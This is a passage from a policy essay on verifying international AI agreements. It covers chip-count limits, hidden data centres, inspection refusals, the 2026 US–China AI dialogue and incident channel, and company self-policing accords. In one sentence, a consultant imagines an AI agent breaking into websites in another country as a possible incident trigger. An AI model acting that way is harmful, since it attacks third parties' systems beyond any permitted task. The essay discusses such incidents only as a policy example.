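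Weak methods may still be useful together. If three independent methods each had a one-in-ten chance of exposing a violation, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one did, more than the 20 per cent the example required. But methods that rely on people are less independent than this calculation assumes, because a violation known to very few employees is hard for interviewers, whistleblower programmes and spies alike to discover.

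### Three objections

Better algorithms could make a limit on chips obsolete. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today and that efficiency doubles every year. After three years it takes 1,250, so a state could train the model while staying below a limit of 5,000 chips. DeepSeek's R1 appeared to show that this was already happening. Baker and colleagues reply that even after such advances, the most advanced models still need thousands of specialised chips, and that the number is growing. They also intend their threshold to change with the scale of leading projects.

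That answers the objection for a state that wants to stay at the frontier, but not for a capability that was at the frontier some years ago and now takes little compute. Baker and colleagues concede that even small-scale use of an advanced model might be dangerous. An agreement that relied on counting chips could delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it indefinitely.

A second worry is that a state might have secret data centres. Epoch AI has located sites with less than half of the world's estimated capacity, but much of the rest is in sites it has not looked for, such as small or older ones, rather than hidden ones. Chip sales provide a separate check on the total. In January 2026, Epoch AI used company accounts and analysts' estimates to calculate that the world had computing capacity equal to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15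 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If an agreement required a state to account for every chip it had bought or made, inspectors could compare the total with what they found at declared sites.

Relying on such totals is dangerous because gaps in old records can look like hidden weapons, as they did in Iraq. States would therefore do better to start counting chips before they disagree about the results. The naval treaties also suggest that small discrepancies need not matter. Britain accepted that spies would miss minor breaches of the tonnage limits, because a breach large enough to threaten Britain would be visible.

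A government might also refuse to admit any inspectors. Baker and colleagues say that other states could then presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The second option is better because a compliant state may still refuse if inspections would expose it to attack, as the Iraqi case suggests. If the agreement sets a fixed penalty for refusal, such as losing access to foreign chips, other states can respond without having to decide whether the state is hiding a violation. The penalty must also be milder than whatever a compliant state fears from inspection, or that state would no longer be willing to sign.

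### Can any current arrangement let one state verify another?

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' descriptions, the two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November. The announced terms do not mention inspections, declarations of chips or tests of models.

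The incident channel was also still vague. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported that the White House had not said when it would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for passing those reports on.

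Such a channel would let a government explain an accident before its rival mistook it for an attack. It would not provide general verification, because each side would decide what to report. The victim of a break-in could partly check a report about it against its own records, but a rival could not check a report that nothing had gone wrong. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, which is the security side of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

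Better verification might not lead to a more ambitious agreement. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) treats proving compliance without exposure to espionage as a technical challenge, and first asks why adversaries negotiate at all. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

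Two American arrangements from the same month deal with companies instead of foreign governments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) describes it as a form of self-policing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them. He committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither arrangement, as announced, gives China or any other state a right to see the results.

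Embedded evaluators resemble one of the remedies Coe and Vaynman suggest, a third party that has full access but reports only whether a state is complying. For evaluators in American laboratories to play that role, China would have to trust them to report an American violation, and the United States would have to trust that no foreign intelligence service could use them. Iraq stopped trusting UNSCOM, which was supposed to be a neutral inspectorate, to keep foreign intelligence services from using it.
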